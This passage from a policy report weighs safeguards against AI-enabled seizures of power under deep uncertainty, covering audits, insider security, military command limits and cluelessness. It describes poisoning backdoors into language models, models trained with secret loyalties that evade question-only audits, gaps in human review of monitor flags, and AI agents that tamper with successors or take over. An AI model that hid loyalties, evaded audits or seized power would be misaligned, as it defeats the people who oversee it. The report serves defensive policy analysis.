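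Others defend sets of probabilities without relying on maximin. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga asks too much and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They accept a rule that permits refusing both bets, as long as it doesn't require this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if Elga's argument worked, it would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. Someone who can't rank a career in music against one in medicine may also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than necessary.

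*Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts 2013) treats an imprecise probability as a case of vagueness, like the question of exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. One way to develop the idea is to call a choice definitely wrong if it is wrong under every exact probability in the set. Any exact probability of rain makes at least one of Elga's bets worth taking, so refusing both is definitely wrong, even though it may be vague which one you should take. This approach keeps the set of probabilities without permitting you to refuse both bets. It gives the ministers little help with a single safeguard, because it is then vague whether they should buy it.

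Elga has identified a real drawback of the permissive rules, but has not shown that sets of probabilities are irrational. Even if they were irrational, ministers could still disagree about the safeguard. Elga says explicitly that two people with the same evidence might both be rational while holding different precise probabilities, so one minister could be certain that the right number is 0.1% and another that it is 5%.

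### Are the endpoints any less arbitrary?

If the ministers cannot justify a single probability, it is hard to see how they can justify a range that stops at exactly 10%, since both endpoints also seem arbitrary. They could treat the endpoints as uncertain and use a set of possible ranges, but that set would need boundaries too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Jon Williamson, who thinks people should avoid this regress by keeping to a single probability.

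According to the encyclopedia, people should describe their beliefs in as much detail as the problem requires. For example, an engineer working out the path of a cannonball can ignore the moon's gravity, but someone predicting the tides has to include it.

The best reply is that an endpoint doesn't have to be exact if every defensible endpoint leads to the same decision. The ministers buy the 1-unit safeguard under maximin if the top of the range is above 0.5%, and under minimax regret if it is above about 1%, so they buy it whether the top is 3%, 10% or 40%. They only have to judge whether an estimate somewhat above 1% is reasonable, which is easier than deciding how much credence it deserves. Someone who uses a single probability also needs to know only whether it is above 0.5%, but to find out they have to weigh the high estimates against the low ones, and the evidence doesn't show how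 to weight them.

This reply works only for cheap safeguards. Under maximin, the ministers would pay at most 200 units times the top of the range for a one-fifth cut in the risk, which is 20 units if the top is 10% and 10 units if it is 5%. Davidson's reasoning about the United States supported figures up to almost 30%, which would justify paying nearly 60 units. Ministers who ruled out no probability would have a top of 100% and would pay up to 200 units, a fifth of the harm of a seizure. Under minimax regret, each amount is roughly half as large but depends on the top of the range in the same way.

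The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed rating each probability in the set by how reliable it is, and applying maximin only to those that are reliable enough. The ministers could then drop an estimate that rests on a chain of guesses, but they would have to decide where to set the cut-off. If a safeguard costs 1 unit, almost any cut-off that keeps some estimates above 1% gives the same answer. If it costs 15, the answer depends on whether the cut-off keeps an estimate of 10%, so in choosing the cut-off the ministers would also be deciding whether to buy the safeguard.

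## Which safeguards are worth having whatever the probability, and which can wait?

A wide range of probabilities can justify an inexpensive safeguard, but only if the range extends above the probability at which the safeguard's expected benefits equal its cost. If a safeguard's other benefits already justify its cost, it is worth having whatever the probability, so people who disagree about the risk can still agree to adopt it.

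### Three tests

A no-regret measure is one whose benefits exceed its costs even if the risk it addresses turns out to be negligible. The invented safeguard costs 1 unit and is worth 200p units against a seizure of power, where p is the probability of a seizure without it. Suppose it also brings b units of unrelated benefits, for instance by catching foreign spies who have tampered with a model. Its net value is:

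b + 200p − 1

The safeguard is no-regret if b is above 1, because the total is then positive even when p is zero.

A low-regret measure narrowly misses that standard. If b is 0.8, the ministers can lose at most 0.2 units, and the break-even probability falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. Other benefits can therefore strengthen the case for a measure considerably even if they don't cover its whole cost.

A robust measure performs acceptably across the whole range of probabilities considered, so someone has to decide what is acceptable. The safeguard with b at 0.8 is low-regret because it wastes little if the risk is tiny. But it isn't a robust plan by itself, because it cuts the risk by only a fifth. If p is 10%, it leaves an 8% chance of a seizure, which few people would accept.

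### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a method called Robust Decision Making in the early 2000s. Planners usually make a forecast and choose the best plan for it. In Lempert's method, they test a plan in many possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails, then revise it and test it again. According to Mengesha and colleagues, related methods have shaped US defence planning, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection.

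Suppose a defence ministry plans to audit every military AI model once, before buying it. The plan fails if the supplier updates the model afterwards, if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, or if the auditors work for the person the model is secretly loyal to. The ministry can find these weaknesses without estimating the probability of a coup. It could then repeat the audit after each update, give the auditors access to the model's inner workings and have them report to the legislature.

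Each revision costs money, though, and no revision can prevent every failure. The ministry eventually has to decide which failures are too unlikely to guard against, and it needs rough probabilities to do that. At least these are for narrower events, such as a supplier changing a model after an audit, and there may be some evidence about them.

### The capability-planning pilot

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues applied the same principles to what a government should be able to do in an AI crisis. They covered power concentration, loss of control over AI, and AI-related biological and cyber threats.

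The team chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. For power concentration, they varied whether anyone intended the outcome, whether the people using the AI had the authority to do so, and whether the AI acted by itself or waited for human approval. Where several scenarios fitted one of the eight resulting combinations, they took the most severe. They defined a capability as an action paired with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. They judged whether each capability would help in a given scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, and what harm it might do.

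The full exercise would compare 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, but the team rated only 13 capabilities, each at most twice. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation before the crisis, and governments looked less able to improvise against power concentration and loss of control than against biological and cyber threats.

Mengesha and colleagues then ranked the 13 capabilities under five decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost all of them. If a larger study confirmed this, a government could start preparing before its ministers agreed on how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities likely to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use came first with 32%.

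Some of the agreement arises because four of the five rules require the same moderate level of effectiveness and differ only in their other conditions. The fifth rule, which requires more effectiveness, produced a different order.

The pilot's definition of "no-regret" is also looser than the strict test. A capability counts as no-regret in a scenario if it helps there without serious side effects. But every scenario is a crisis, so the ratings can't show whether the capability would be worth its cost if no crisis came.

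Mengesha and colleagues say that their specific ranking is tentative. They also acknowledge that leaving the scenarios unweighted still involves judgement, because the choice of scenarios then acts as a set of weights. The US government once derived a list of emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism.

The main limitation for seizure of power is that the pilot's ratings cover crisis response more than prevention. The pilot assumes a generally competent government, but the head of that government may be the person seizing power. In one power-concentration scenario, no capability was indispensable, and the team suggested that either the list had a gap or the problem was not suited to crisis response. Most of the safeguards in dispute have to work earlier, while a company is training a model or an army is buying one.

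### Audits for secret loyalties

A government would want to know whether its models had hidden aims even if nobody ever tried to seize power with AI. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider foreign states the most likely to tamper with advanced models. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in models of several sizes. Filtering the training data may not prevent this. They calculate that even if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would succeed by poisoning about 0.0003% of a very large training set.

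Auditors can use the same tools to look for many kinds of hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditing methods on 56 models, each built with one of 14 behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. These behaviours include secret loyalties, flattering deference to users and opposition to AI regulation. A government that bought such tools to find foreign backdoors would also get some protection against a coup at little extra cost.

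How much protection an audit gives depends on what the auditors can see. In one experiment described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, auditors found a hidden goal only when they had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. A team that could only question the model failed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that people can already train openly available models to have loyalties that question-only audits miss. Better audits need access that companies guard, and examining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes a lot of computing power.

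Resistance to audits would depend on which loyalty the auditors were looking for. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the US executive branch has good reason to catch a model that favours its developer, but no reason to catch one that favours the executive. Yet all the bodies in a position to evaluate these models are part of that branch. The foundation wants Congress to give the job to an independent evaluator, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. It thinks AI companies might cooperate, because if an official asked a company to install a loyalty, a company that expected an audit could reply that the auditors would find it.

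### Security against insiders

Companies can require several people to approve a model before its release, keep logs that nobody can alter, and check that the model in use is the one they approved. These controls hinder spies, disgruntled employees, and AI agents that might tamper with their successors. Most companies would want some of them however unlikely an AI-enabled seizure of power is.

Banerjee and Aarne say that many safeguards of this kind impose "significant productivity taxes". A full record of every training step would probably overwhelm a company's storage, and dividing knowledge between teams slows their work.

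Securing a company against its executives is harder, because they can often override controls, find a business reason for unusual access and influence internal reviews. A company has commercial reasons to stop an engineer from secretly altering a model, but a chief executive has little reason to pay for controls on themselves. Shareholders might want such controls, since unaccountable leaders can harm a company, as Banerjee and Aarne illustrate with Enron and Theranos. Security against junior staff probably passes the strict test, but the case for extending it to executives depends more on the risk of a seizure.

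### Transparency and whistleblower protection

Governments have reasons unrelated to coups to want better information from AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) is about the risk of humans losing control as companies delegate AI research to AI agents. The paper reports that companies disclose their progress towards this delegation voluntarily and sporadically, each with its own measures. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50. If an executive told AI agents to build a secret loyalty into a model, few people would be likely to see it.

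A common reporting standard would take up some staff time at companies and perhaps make them disclose some information they now keep secret. California's SB 53 has imposed some duties since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. In October, a White House task force told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Preventing a seizure requires more specific information, especially about who can change a model's instructions and whom it obeys when two people's orders conflict. Companies may be less willing to publish that information, and armies may be even less willing.

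Whistleblower protection nearly passes the strict test because it also helps to expose fraud and ordinary safety failures. Its drawbacks are mainly leaked secrets and unfounded complaints, which companies will cite when they oppose it. But it works only while people are present to notice something wrong. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. As that share grows, employees will see less of the work and have fewer chances to notice problems they could report.

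### Buying from several suppliers

Governments often buy from several suppliers to get better prices and avoid depending on one company that might fail. Davidson and colleagues recommend the same for critical AI systems, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest that officials use one company's AI to check another's work. The supplier that expected to win the whole contract would object, and the government would have to test and connect several systems instead of one.

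The United States already does part of this for ordinary reasons. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. But if one company's model handles logistics and another's handles intelligence, neither checks the other, and a secretly loyal model still controls its own area. Having several suppliers also doesn't help if every model openly obeys the same president.

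### Limits on military AI command

Torges describes how automation is already starting to remove people who could question or refuse an order. In the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs several drones, which replace pilots who might have hesitated. The danger grows as fewer people or machines control a decisive share of the force, long before the whole force is automated.

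Commanders welcome authenticated orders and limits on how much of the force can be controlled from any one point, because without them an enemy could forge orders or take over much of the force by hacking one machine. Both safeguards are therefore worth having even if nobody at home is planning a coup.

Commanders will often resist having to get a second person's consent or use machines that refuse illegal orders, because both constrain them. But these checks have other uses. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that AI advice on the use of force can lead to misidentified targets and unintended escalation even when a human is formally in charge. A second person might catch some of these mistakes, but getting consent takes time, and the delay may cause an army to lose to a faster one.

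How much a second-signature rule would hamper an army depends on which decisions it covers. Requiring a second signature for every missile interception could be disastrous, but requiring one before armed machines deploy in the country's own capital would do very little harm, because armies seldom need to do that within seconds. The army might therefore lose little from a rule limited to domestic deployment, even if a coup was never likely, though a leader who wanted the option of a coup would still oppose it.

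### What companies had promised by December 2026

The outside audits closest to happening are those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed in September. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

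The companies have agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for the board committee to meet by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In early December neither deadline had passed. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, includes "police yourselves" in a summary of the terms offered to the companies.

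The risks Mascellino lists from the accord are cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other systems in unintended ways. Secret loyalties are not on the list, but auditors might still look for them when checking a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims it should. The auditors will report to the board committee, which is a weak check on a chief executive who, like Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, controls the shareholder vote and can therefore replace the directors. The accord also applies only to companies, so it does not limit how a president or a general uses the AI they buy.

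### Why the easy measures settle so little

Several of these safeguards have one version worth having for its other benefits and a stricter version aimed at the people in charge. Treating the two versions as one can make the stricter version wrongly seem worth having whatever the probability of a seizure of power.

Suppose an ordinary audit costs 1 unit and brings 2 units of other benefits. Making the auditors independent of the government costs another 0.8 units and brings another 0.2 units of other benefits. The package costs 1.8 units and returns 2.2 even if the risk of a seizure is zero, so it passes the strict test. But in that case the ministers would do better to buy the ordinary audit alone. Independence is worth adding only if the reduction in seizure risk is worth at least the remaining 0.6 units. If independence cuts the risk by a fifth, it breaks even at a seizure probability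 of 0.3%.

A sceptic can therefore support the ordinary audit and reject the independent one without being inconsistent. The ordinary audit also does little to support the case for prioritizing seizure of power, because a government would want it to catch foreign spies even if it had never heard of AI-enabled coups. The strict test sets the risk to zero, so it can show that a safeguard is worth its cost but not that this risk deserves priority.

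Few of the stricter safeguards are worth having whatever the probability of a seizure of power, but some cost so little that even a low probability would justify them. Most ministers may accept that the probability is at least that high, but the people these safeguards constrain have the most influence over whether anyone adopts them.

### When waiting is worth it

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined decisions to develop natural areas when the damage cannot be undone. Suppose a dam would flood a valley, and people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth. If they wait, they can still build later, but once they build, they can't get the valley back. Waiting therefore has an extra value, called option value, even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

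Waiting to pay for safeguards can leave a government with fewer options than paying for them now. A ministry that pays for an audit can cancel it next year and lose only the fee. It may find it much harder to add checks to an army of robots that already obeys one person, partly because that person would have to agree. Buying the robots may therefore be hard to reverse, and including a safeguard in the contract keeps the government's options open.

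Suppose the ministers can add the invented safeguard to a contract for 1 unit now, or for 5 units after the army has bought its machines. They think p is between 0.001% and 10%, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. If they learned p exactly by the later date, they would pay the 5 units only if p was above 2.5%, which has about a 15% chance. After subtracting the price, waiting is worth about 0.9 units on average and buying now about 1.2. Waiting would be better only if the later price were below about 3.3 units.

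That comparison overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that no seizure happens in the meantime and that the ministers learn the exact probability. If the range cannot narrow, they learn nothing. They would then decline to pay 5 units for an expected benefit of 2.2, and lose the net gain of 1.2 units they could have had by buying earlier. If the price stays at 1 unit, waiting makes no difference in this example.

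Better safeguards may still become available. Auditing methods are at an early stage, and a ministry that signed a ten-year contract for today's tools might miss much better ones. It can avoid this by buying audits a year at a time and funding research into better tools. Detailed rules for robots that no army has designed can wait, since the rules would probably need rewriting.

Other measures lose value if they are delayed. Auditors can't inspect training records that a company never kept, so it makes sense to require companies to keep the most important ones even before anyone knows how to use them fully. A right to inspect a supplier's model is easiest to obtain before the government depends on that supplier. Pistillo and colleagues say that leading companies expect to hand AI research over completely to AI agents in 2027 or 2028. If so, whistleblowers and human reviewers may have only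 a year or two in which they can do much inside those companies. Armies will probably change more slowly, but they sign some of the relevant contracts years in advance.

### Commitments that take effect later

A government can also decide now to act if it sees an agreed warning sign, without having to predict when the sign will appear. AI companies call such promises if-then commitments. A company commits to taking a certain precaution if a model shows a certain dangerous ability.

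This could resolve a good part of the disagreement about seizure of power. The two invented forecasters differed mainly over whether a major army would automate. The sceptic put the overall chance of a seizure at 0.05%, which makes the 1-unit safeguard worth only 0.1 units. If the army did automate, though, the sceptic would put the chance at 5% and the worried forecaster at 20%, making the safeguard worth 10 units to one and 40 to the other. Both should therefore agree today to adopt it if the army automates, which the sceptic thinks has only a 1% chance of happening.

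The sign that triggers spending has to appear early enough for the ministers to act on it. If they wait until the army can act without soldiers' consent, its commander may already be able to ignore them. An earlier sign would be the first large order for armed machines that need no operator, or a rise in the share of the force that one person can direct. Mengesha and colleagues do not say which signs should trigger spending.

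People must also be able to tell when the sign has appeared and enforce what follows. AI companies' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed one. Companies tend to abandon voluntary restraint under commercial pressure, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes any slowdown conditional on what its rivals do. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. A legislature could make that harder by releasing money for automated weapons only after an auditor outside the executive has approved the command system, so that the purchase stops if nobody acts.

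## Could safeguards make seizure or other AI risks more likely?

So far, this report has covered only safeguards that, at worst, cost money and do nothing. But some safeguards could make a seizure of power more likely or increase another danger from AI. That possibility weakens the case for them more than a wide range of probabilities does.

The hypothetical safeguard costs 1 unit and has a benefit of 200p, where p is the probability of a seizure without it. The benefit is positive whether p is 0.001% or 10%, so ministers with different estimates of p disagree only about how much to pay for the safeguard.

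Now suppose that the safeguard might raise the risk by a fifth instead of cutting it by a fifth, and that the ministers give a probability q to its helping. The expected benefit becomes:

200p × q − 200p × (1 − q) = 200p × (2q − 1)

If q is below 50%, the result is negative for every p above zero, and the ministers should refuse the safeguard even if it is free. If p is 1.1%, the mean from the earlier example, q has to be at least 73% to justify paying 1 unit. Showing that p is large doesn't settle whether to adopt the safeguard, because a larger p increases both the expected harm that a working safeguard prevents and the expected harm that a backfiring one adds. When p is 10%, each amount is 20 units.

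### How a safeguard could backfire

Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power, but 80,000 Hours warns that it may make it easier for officials. This could increase the total risk. In nonplus's 23% estimate, routes led by the head of an AI company made up about 8 percentage points. Suppose an oversight law removes a quarter of that, or 2 points, and that the governments it would strengthen account for 10 of the other 15 points. The law would then increase the total risk if it made a seizure by those governments more than a fifth more likely, because that would add more than the 2 points it removed.

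Whether safeguards make seizure more likely depends largely on what the law lets officials do. If the president's appointees can change a model's instructions or replace a company's executives, they gain some of the means for a coup. They gain far less if the law only lets independent auditors inspect the model and report to the legislature. One reader of Davidson's work described, without predicting it, a cynical future in which leaders cite the danger of a coup to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI companies.

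Publicity about the danger can also suggest plans to people who might seize power. 80,000 Hours considers audits and transparency measures harder to misuse than detailed accounts of how a seizure might happen. Research on audits still carries some risk, because the detection experiment Davidson proposed would teach one team how to hide a loyalty in a model. Publicity does less harm when the people who might use a plan would have thought of it anyway. An executive whose AI surpasses every human strategist probably doesn't need a public report, but a general without such AI might learn something from it.

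Warnings could also lead people to try to seize power because they expect others to. Suppose two factions would both rather leave things as they are. Each would lose 100 units if the other took power, but only 30 if it moved first, which would reliably stop the other. Each faction should move first if it thinks the other has more than a 30% chance of trying. If public warnings raise both sides' estimates from 20% to 40%, both have reason to attempt a seizure that neither wanted. An audit that both sides trust could bring the estimates back down. 80,000 Hours recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" in place of "power grabs", and expects campaigns against the danger to provoke opposition from people who stand to gain from concentrated power.

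Wider access to advanced AI would stop any one group from having capabilities nobody else has, but it could also help more people make biological weapons. Where public release is unsafe, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best systems with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. This would prevent exclusive access while keeping the most dangerous capabilities from the public.

Work on other AI risks can make seizure of power more likely. People who want power may hesitate to use AI for a coup if they fear that it will turn on them. Researchers who make AI more reliably obedient remove that deterrent, unless they also train it to refuse illegal orders.

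80,000 Hours does not estimate the probability of any of these effects. All of them are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly reasoning about incentives, as is the evidence for the danger of a seizure itself.

### Could preventing a human takeover lead to an AI takeover?

In a 2025 forum post announcing the report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson said the case for working on the problem was strong even if human takeover was only a tenth as bad as misaligned AI takeover, because so few people were working on it. A commenter objected that, on that assumption, a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen. The commenter argued that much of the danger of misaligned takeover comes from competition, which pushes developers to neglect safety, and that a single ruler who controlled all advanced AI would end that competition.

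To work through the objection, suppose misaligned takeover has a loss of 100, human takeover a loss of 10, and no takeover a loss of 0. Suppose also that a human takeover rules out a later misaligned one. Let w be the chance that misaligned AI takes over if a safeguard prevents the human takeover. Prevention then changes the expected loss from 10 to 100w, so it helps only if w is below 10%. The critic thought that most people who had studied AI risk put the chance of misaligned takeover above 10%. If w is 20%, preventing a human takeover doubles the expected loss to 20.

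But w is the probability of misaligned takeover in cases where a person would otherwise have taken power, and those cases may be unusual. It equals the overall probability of misaligned takeover only if human takeovers are no more common in futures where AI is well aligned than in futures where it isn't. The critic acknowledged this condition.

Lukas Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors on the report, called the objection a good point but rejected the condition. He argued that people who attempt a coup with AI have to trust the AI. They can't easily use other people to control it, because most people would oppose the plan, so a misaligned system could keep the power for itself. If the AI hands power to the person who asked for it, alignment was probably going well, and a misaligned takeover was unlikely anyway.

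Suppose AI is well aligned in half of all possible futures and never takes over in them. In the other half, it takes over 40% of the time unless a person does so first. Without any human takeovers, the overall chance of a misaligned AI takeover is therefore 20%. How much preventing human takeovers changes the risk of AI takeover depends on which half of the futures they would have occurred in.

| Share of human takeovers that occur where AI is well aligned | w | Loss if the human takeover happens | Expected loss if a safeguard prevents it |
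|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 20% | 10 | 20 |
| 75% | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 4% | 10 | 4 |

The critic's conclusion holds in the first row and fails in the last, although both rows have the same overall risk and the same severity for each outcome.

Finnveden's reply also implies that the calculation should count attempts as well as successes. Let x be the chance that an attempt ends with misaligned AI in control, either immediately or later under the new ruler. If the person otherwise keeps power, the expected loss from an attempt is:

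100x + 10 × (1 − x) = 10 + 90x

With no correlation, stopping the attempt leaves an expected loss of 20. Stopping it is still worthwhile if x is above about 11%.

Davidson doubted that a human takeover would greatly reduce the remaining danger. The new ruler of one country would still be competing with other countries, and might remain useful to misaligned AI until it was ready to act alone. Finnveden replied that a country with a big lead could probably soon end the international race too, but agreed that this wouldn't work if the race was very close.

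Davidson also expected a correlation opposite to Finnveden's. If a coup in the United States has become possible, people have probably neglected security and alignment audits, which would also have helped against misaligned AI. Misaligned takeover is then more likely than average. Taken alone, this supports the critic's argument, because it raises w. If w is 40%, stopping an attempt is worthwhile only if x is above a third. But the same neglect also raises x, because it would make the attempt easier for misaligned AI to exploit.

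Nobody has measured either correlation, so the objection can't show that preventing a human takeover is harmful. It does show that prevention isn't automatically good if human takeover is much less bad than AI takeover. That premise is disputed, and Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* leans towards the opposite view. If the two outcomes were equally bad, replacing one with the other would add no harm.

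### Judging each safeguard separately

Most safeguards against human takeover also reduce other AI risks. Davidson told the critic that people should be very cautious about any measure that reduces the risk of human takeover but increases the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, though he thought such measures were uncommon. If the winner of an AI race can personally dominate everyone else, developers have more reason to race, so safeguards that prevent such dominance should also reduce recklessness. Misaligned AI might also gain influence by offering greedy people more power, a strategy Davidson compared with the conquistadors' use of divide and rule. Strong checks on people who seek power would make that harder.

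His judgements about particular measures were as follows.

| Measure | Human takeover | Misaligned takeover | Davidson's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | Less likely | Less likely | Auditors can look for hidden aims whatever their origin |
| Security against tampering with models | Less likely | Less likely | Neither insiders nor AI can easily pass hidden aims to later models |
| Clear rules for military and government AI | Less likely | Less likely | People and AI both have less room to misuse their position |
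| Transparency about capabilities and computing power | Less likely | Probably less likely | Someone who trusted one company to solve alignment might disagree |
| Merging AI development into one central project | More likely | Less likely | This was a guess, and he thought that people worried about human takeover should be wary of opposing such a project |

An audit can be worth having even on the critic's assumptions. Suppose it prevents a human takeover in 2 out of every 100 futures, and that w is 20% with no risk of misaligned takeover after a human one. Each prevention adds 10 units to the expected loss, so the two add an average of 0.2 units per future. If the audit also prevents a misaligned takeover in 1 of the 100 futures, it reduces the expected loss by an average of 1 unit, which outweighs the added 0.2. It would break even if it prevented one misaligned takeover in every 500 futures.

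Opposing a central AI project is a harder case. Suppose that keeping several companies in competition cuts the chance of human takeover by 5 percentage points, that human takeover is a tenth as bad as misaligned takeover, and that the two risks don't otherwise affect each other. Competition would then cancel that benefit if it raised the chance of misaligned takeover by half a percentage point. A funder who supports "safeguards against seizure" as a single package could pay for both the audit and a campaign against the central project without noticing that the campaign may undo the audit's reduction in the risk of misaligned takeover.

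### Effects that nobody can trace

Ministers can investigate whether an oversight law would empower officials, but not all the effects it might have over the next thousand years. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves asks whether such effects leave us unable to say which of two actions is better.

Suppose you help an old lady across the road. You both reach later parts of your journeys at slightly different times, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay almost certainly changes which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of your help, and these effects matter far more than the help itself.

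Greaves shows that an action's good and bad effects probably don't cancel out. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of n. With 10,000 such effects, the total is on average about 80 units away from zero, so an action with a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit could easily turn out much better or worse than it looked.

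The expected value can still be clear. You have no more reason to think that helping will cause a disaster than that it will prevent one. If you give the two possibilities equal probability, they cancel out, and the difference in expected value is just the foreseeable benefit. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

Greaves's solution relies on the principle of indifference, which requires equal probabilities when the evidence favours neither possibility. The principle can give conflicting answers. If you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, treating "red" and "not red" equally gives red a probability of one half, but treating ten possible colours equally gives it one tenth. She thinks the principle works well enough for cases like the old lady's. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex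 cases fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than she believes.

Safeguards against seizure are a complex case because there are specific reasons to expect good effects and different specific reasons to expect bad ones. An oversight law may stop an executive from seizing power, but it may also give a president more power. Because the reasons for expecting each effect differ, the principle of indifference gives no reason to treat the two as equally likely or equally large.

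*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019; journal version 2021) applies this to charity. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for roughly $5,000, while Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. The first looks far better, but its indirect effects could matter much more than the life saved, and nobody can estimate them well. If neither charity is better at every probability in the set, maximality permits giving to either. Mogensen concludes that no compelling decision theory takes this uncertainty seriously, gives due weight to the long-term future and still supports the usual rankings of causes.

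The same thing can happen to the ministers. Suppose they think p may be as high as 10%, and that the safeguard could cut the risk by as much as a fifth or raise it by as much as a twentieth. Buying could then be up to 19 units better than declining or up to 6 units worse, so maximality permits either. It would still permit either if the safeguard were free. Minimax regret favours buying, because the most they could regret buying is 6 units, against 19 for declining. But if the safeguard could also raise the risk by a fifth, the most they could regret buying would be 21 units, so the rule would favour declining.

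Someone could instead estimate all the effects as well as possible and choose the option with the highest expected value. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) reports that Greaves thinks this "sceptical response" may be correct, while Mogensen considers it naive. Ministers who take this approach can act on a 73% chance that the safeguard helps, but they have to defend that figure.

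### Consequences that nobody has thought of

In essays from 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni develops a related problem called unawareness. Greaves's argument can be stated in terms of possible effects that people can describe. But people also overlook some possible effects entirely and understand others only vaguely, and they can't assign a probability to a specific event they haven't thought of.

DiGiovanni doubts that we can assume unknown consequences are as likely to favour an action as to count against it, because the consequences people happen to notice may be a biased sample. The researchers most likely to study safeguards against seizure already think them important, and they may notice benefits more readily than harms. Knowing that this bias is possible doesn't reveal its size, so there is no simple way to correct for it. DiGiovanni concludes that people who want to do the most good for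 everyone over the whole future should suspend judgement about which strategy is better.

If this is right, it applies not only to safeguards but also to buying automated weapons without checks, halting AI development, paying for malaria nets and doing nothing, since all of these have effects we can't trace. A sceptic who cites cluelessness against an audit therefore can't use the same standard to recommend leaving the army's plans alone. Someone who ranks seizure above misaligned takeover because of its effects on the distant future faces the same difficulty.

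### Whether near-term aims escape

Governments and voters can aim to keep their country from becoming a dictatorship in the next 30 years, rather than aim at the best outcome for the whole future. They can then ignore remote effects, such as how an auditor delaying a commuter might change who is born in the year 3000. A commenter on *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* similarly argues that people can know not to kick puppies without knowing what is best for the world impartially. A legislature may likewise have a duty not to build an army that obeys one person, whatever the remote effects.

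A shorter horizon removes most of the effects in Greaves's example, but safeguards could still backfire. An oversight law could help a president seize power within five years, and warnings could start a scramble within months. Unawareness also remains, since officials can miss a consequence only a year away. But over this shorter period, they can look for mistakes and correct some of them. They can ask who would hold each new power, invite critics to plan how a corrupt official would use it, and try an audit at one company before requiring it everywhere. These steps won't prove that a safeguard helps, but they could justify well over 50% confidence that it does.

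This defence supports the claim that some safeguards are worth their drawbacks better than it supports the claim that preventing seizure deserves priority. 80,000 Hours gives the problem high priority partly because a regime run by AI might preserve a dictator's values permanently. Anyone who relies on that argument is counting effects centuries from now, and needs some reason to think today's safeguards would improve them.

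## Is ranking seizure above other AI risks arbitrary?

Ministers who look only 30 years ahead, and who check their safeguards for ways they could backfire, may still find several worth funding. But a critic can agree that all of these are worth funding and still think it arbitrary to rank AI-enabled seizure of power above misaligned AI takeover, engineered pandemics, cyberattacks or gradual disempowerment, because a safeguard can be worth funding even if the risk it addresses isn't the top priority.

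### The objection

The critic's argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. To rank seizure above another AI risk, someone has to know how their probabilities compare.
2. Each probability depends on which past events count as comparable.
3. No neutral rule decides which events those are.
4. A wide prior gives the same reason to act on the other AI risks as it gives to act on seizure.
5. Therefore, priority for seizure reflects a choice of reference class, and someone who chose differently could put another risk first with equal justification.

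If misaligned takeover has a 3% chance of happening in the next 30 years, it is more likely than a coup in a given mature democracy, which has about a 1% chance over the same period based on the historical record. Davidson's rough figure for the United States was 10%, which would make seizure more likely than misaligned takeover. Which risk ranks higher depends on whether the historical record still applies once armies are automated.

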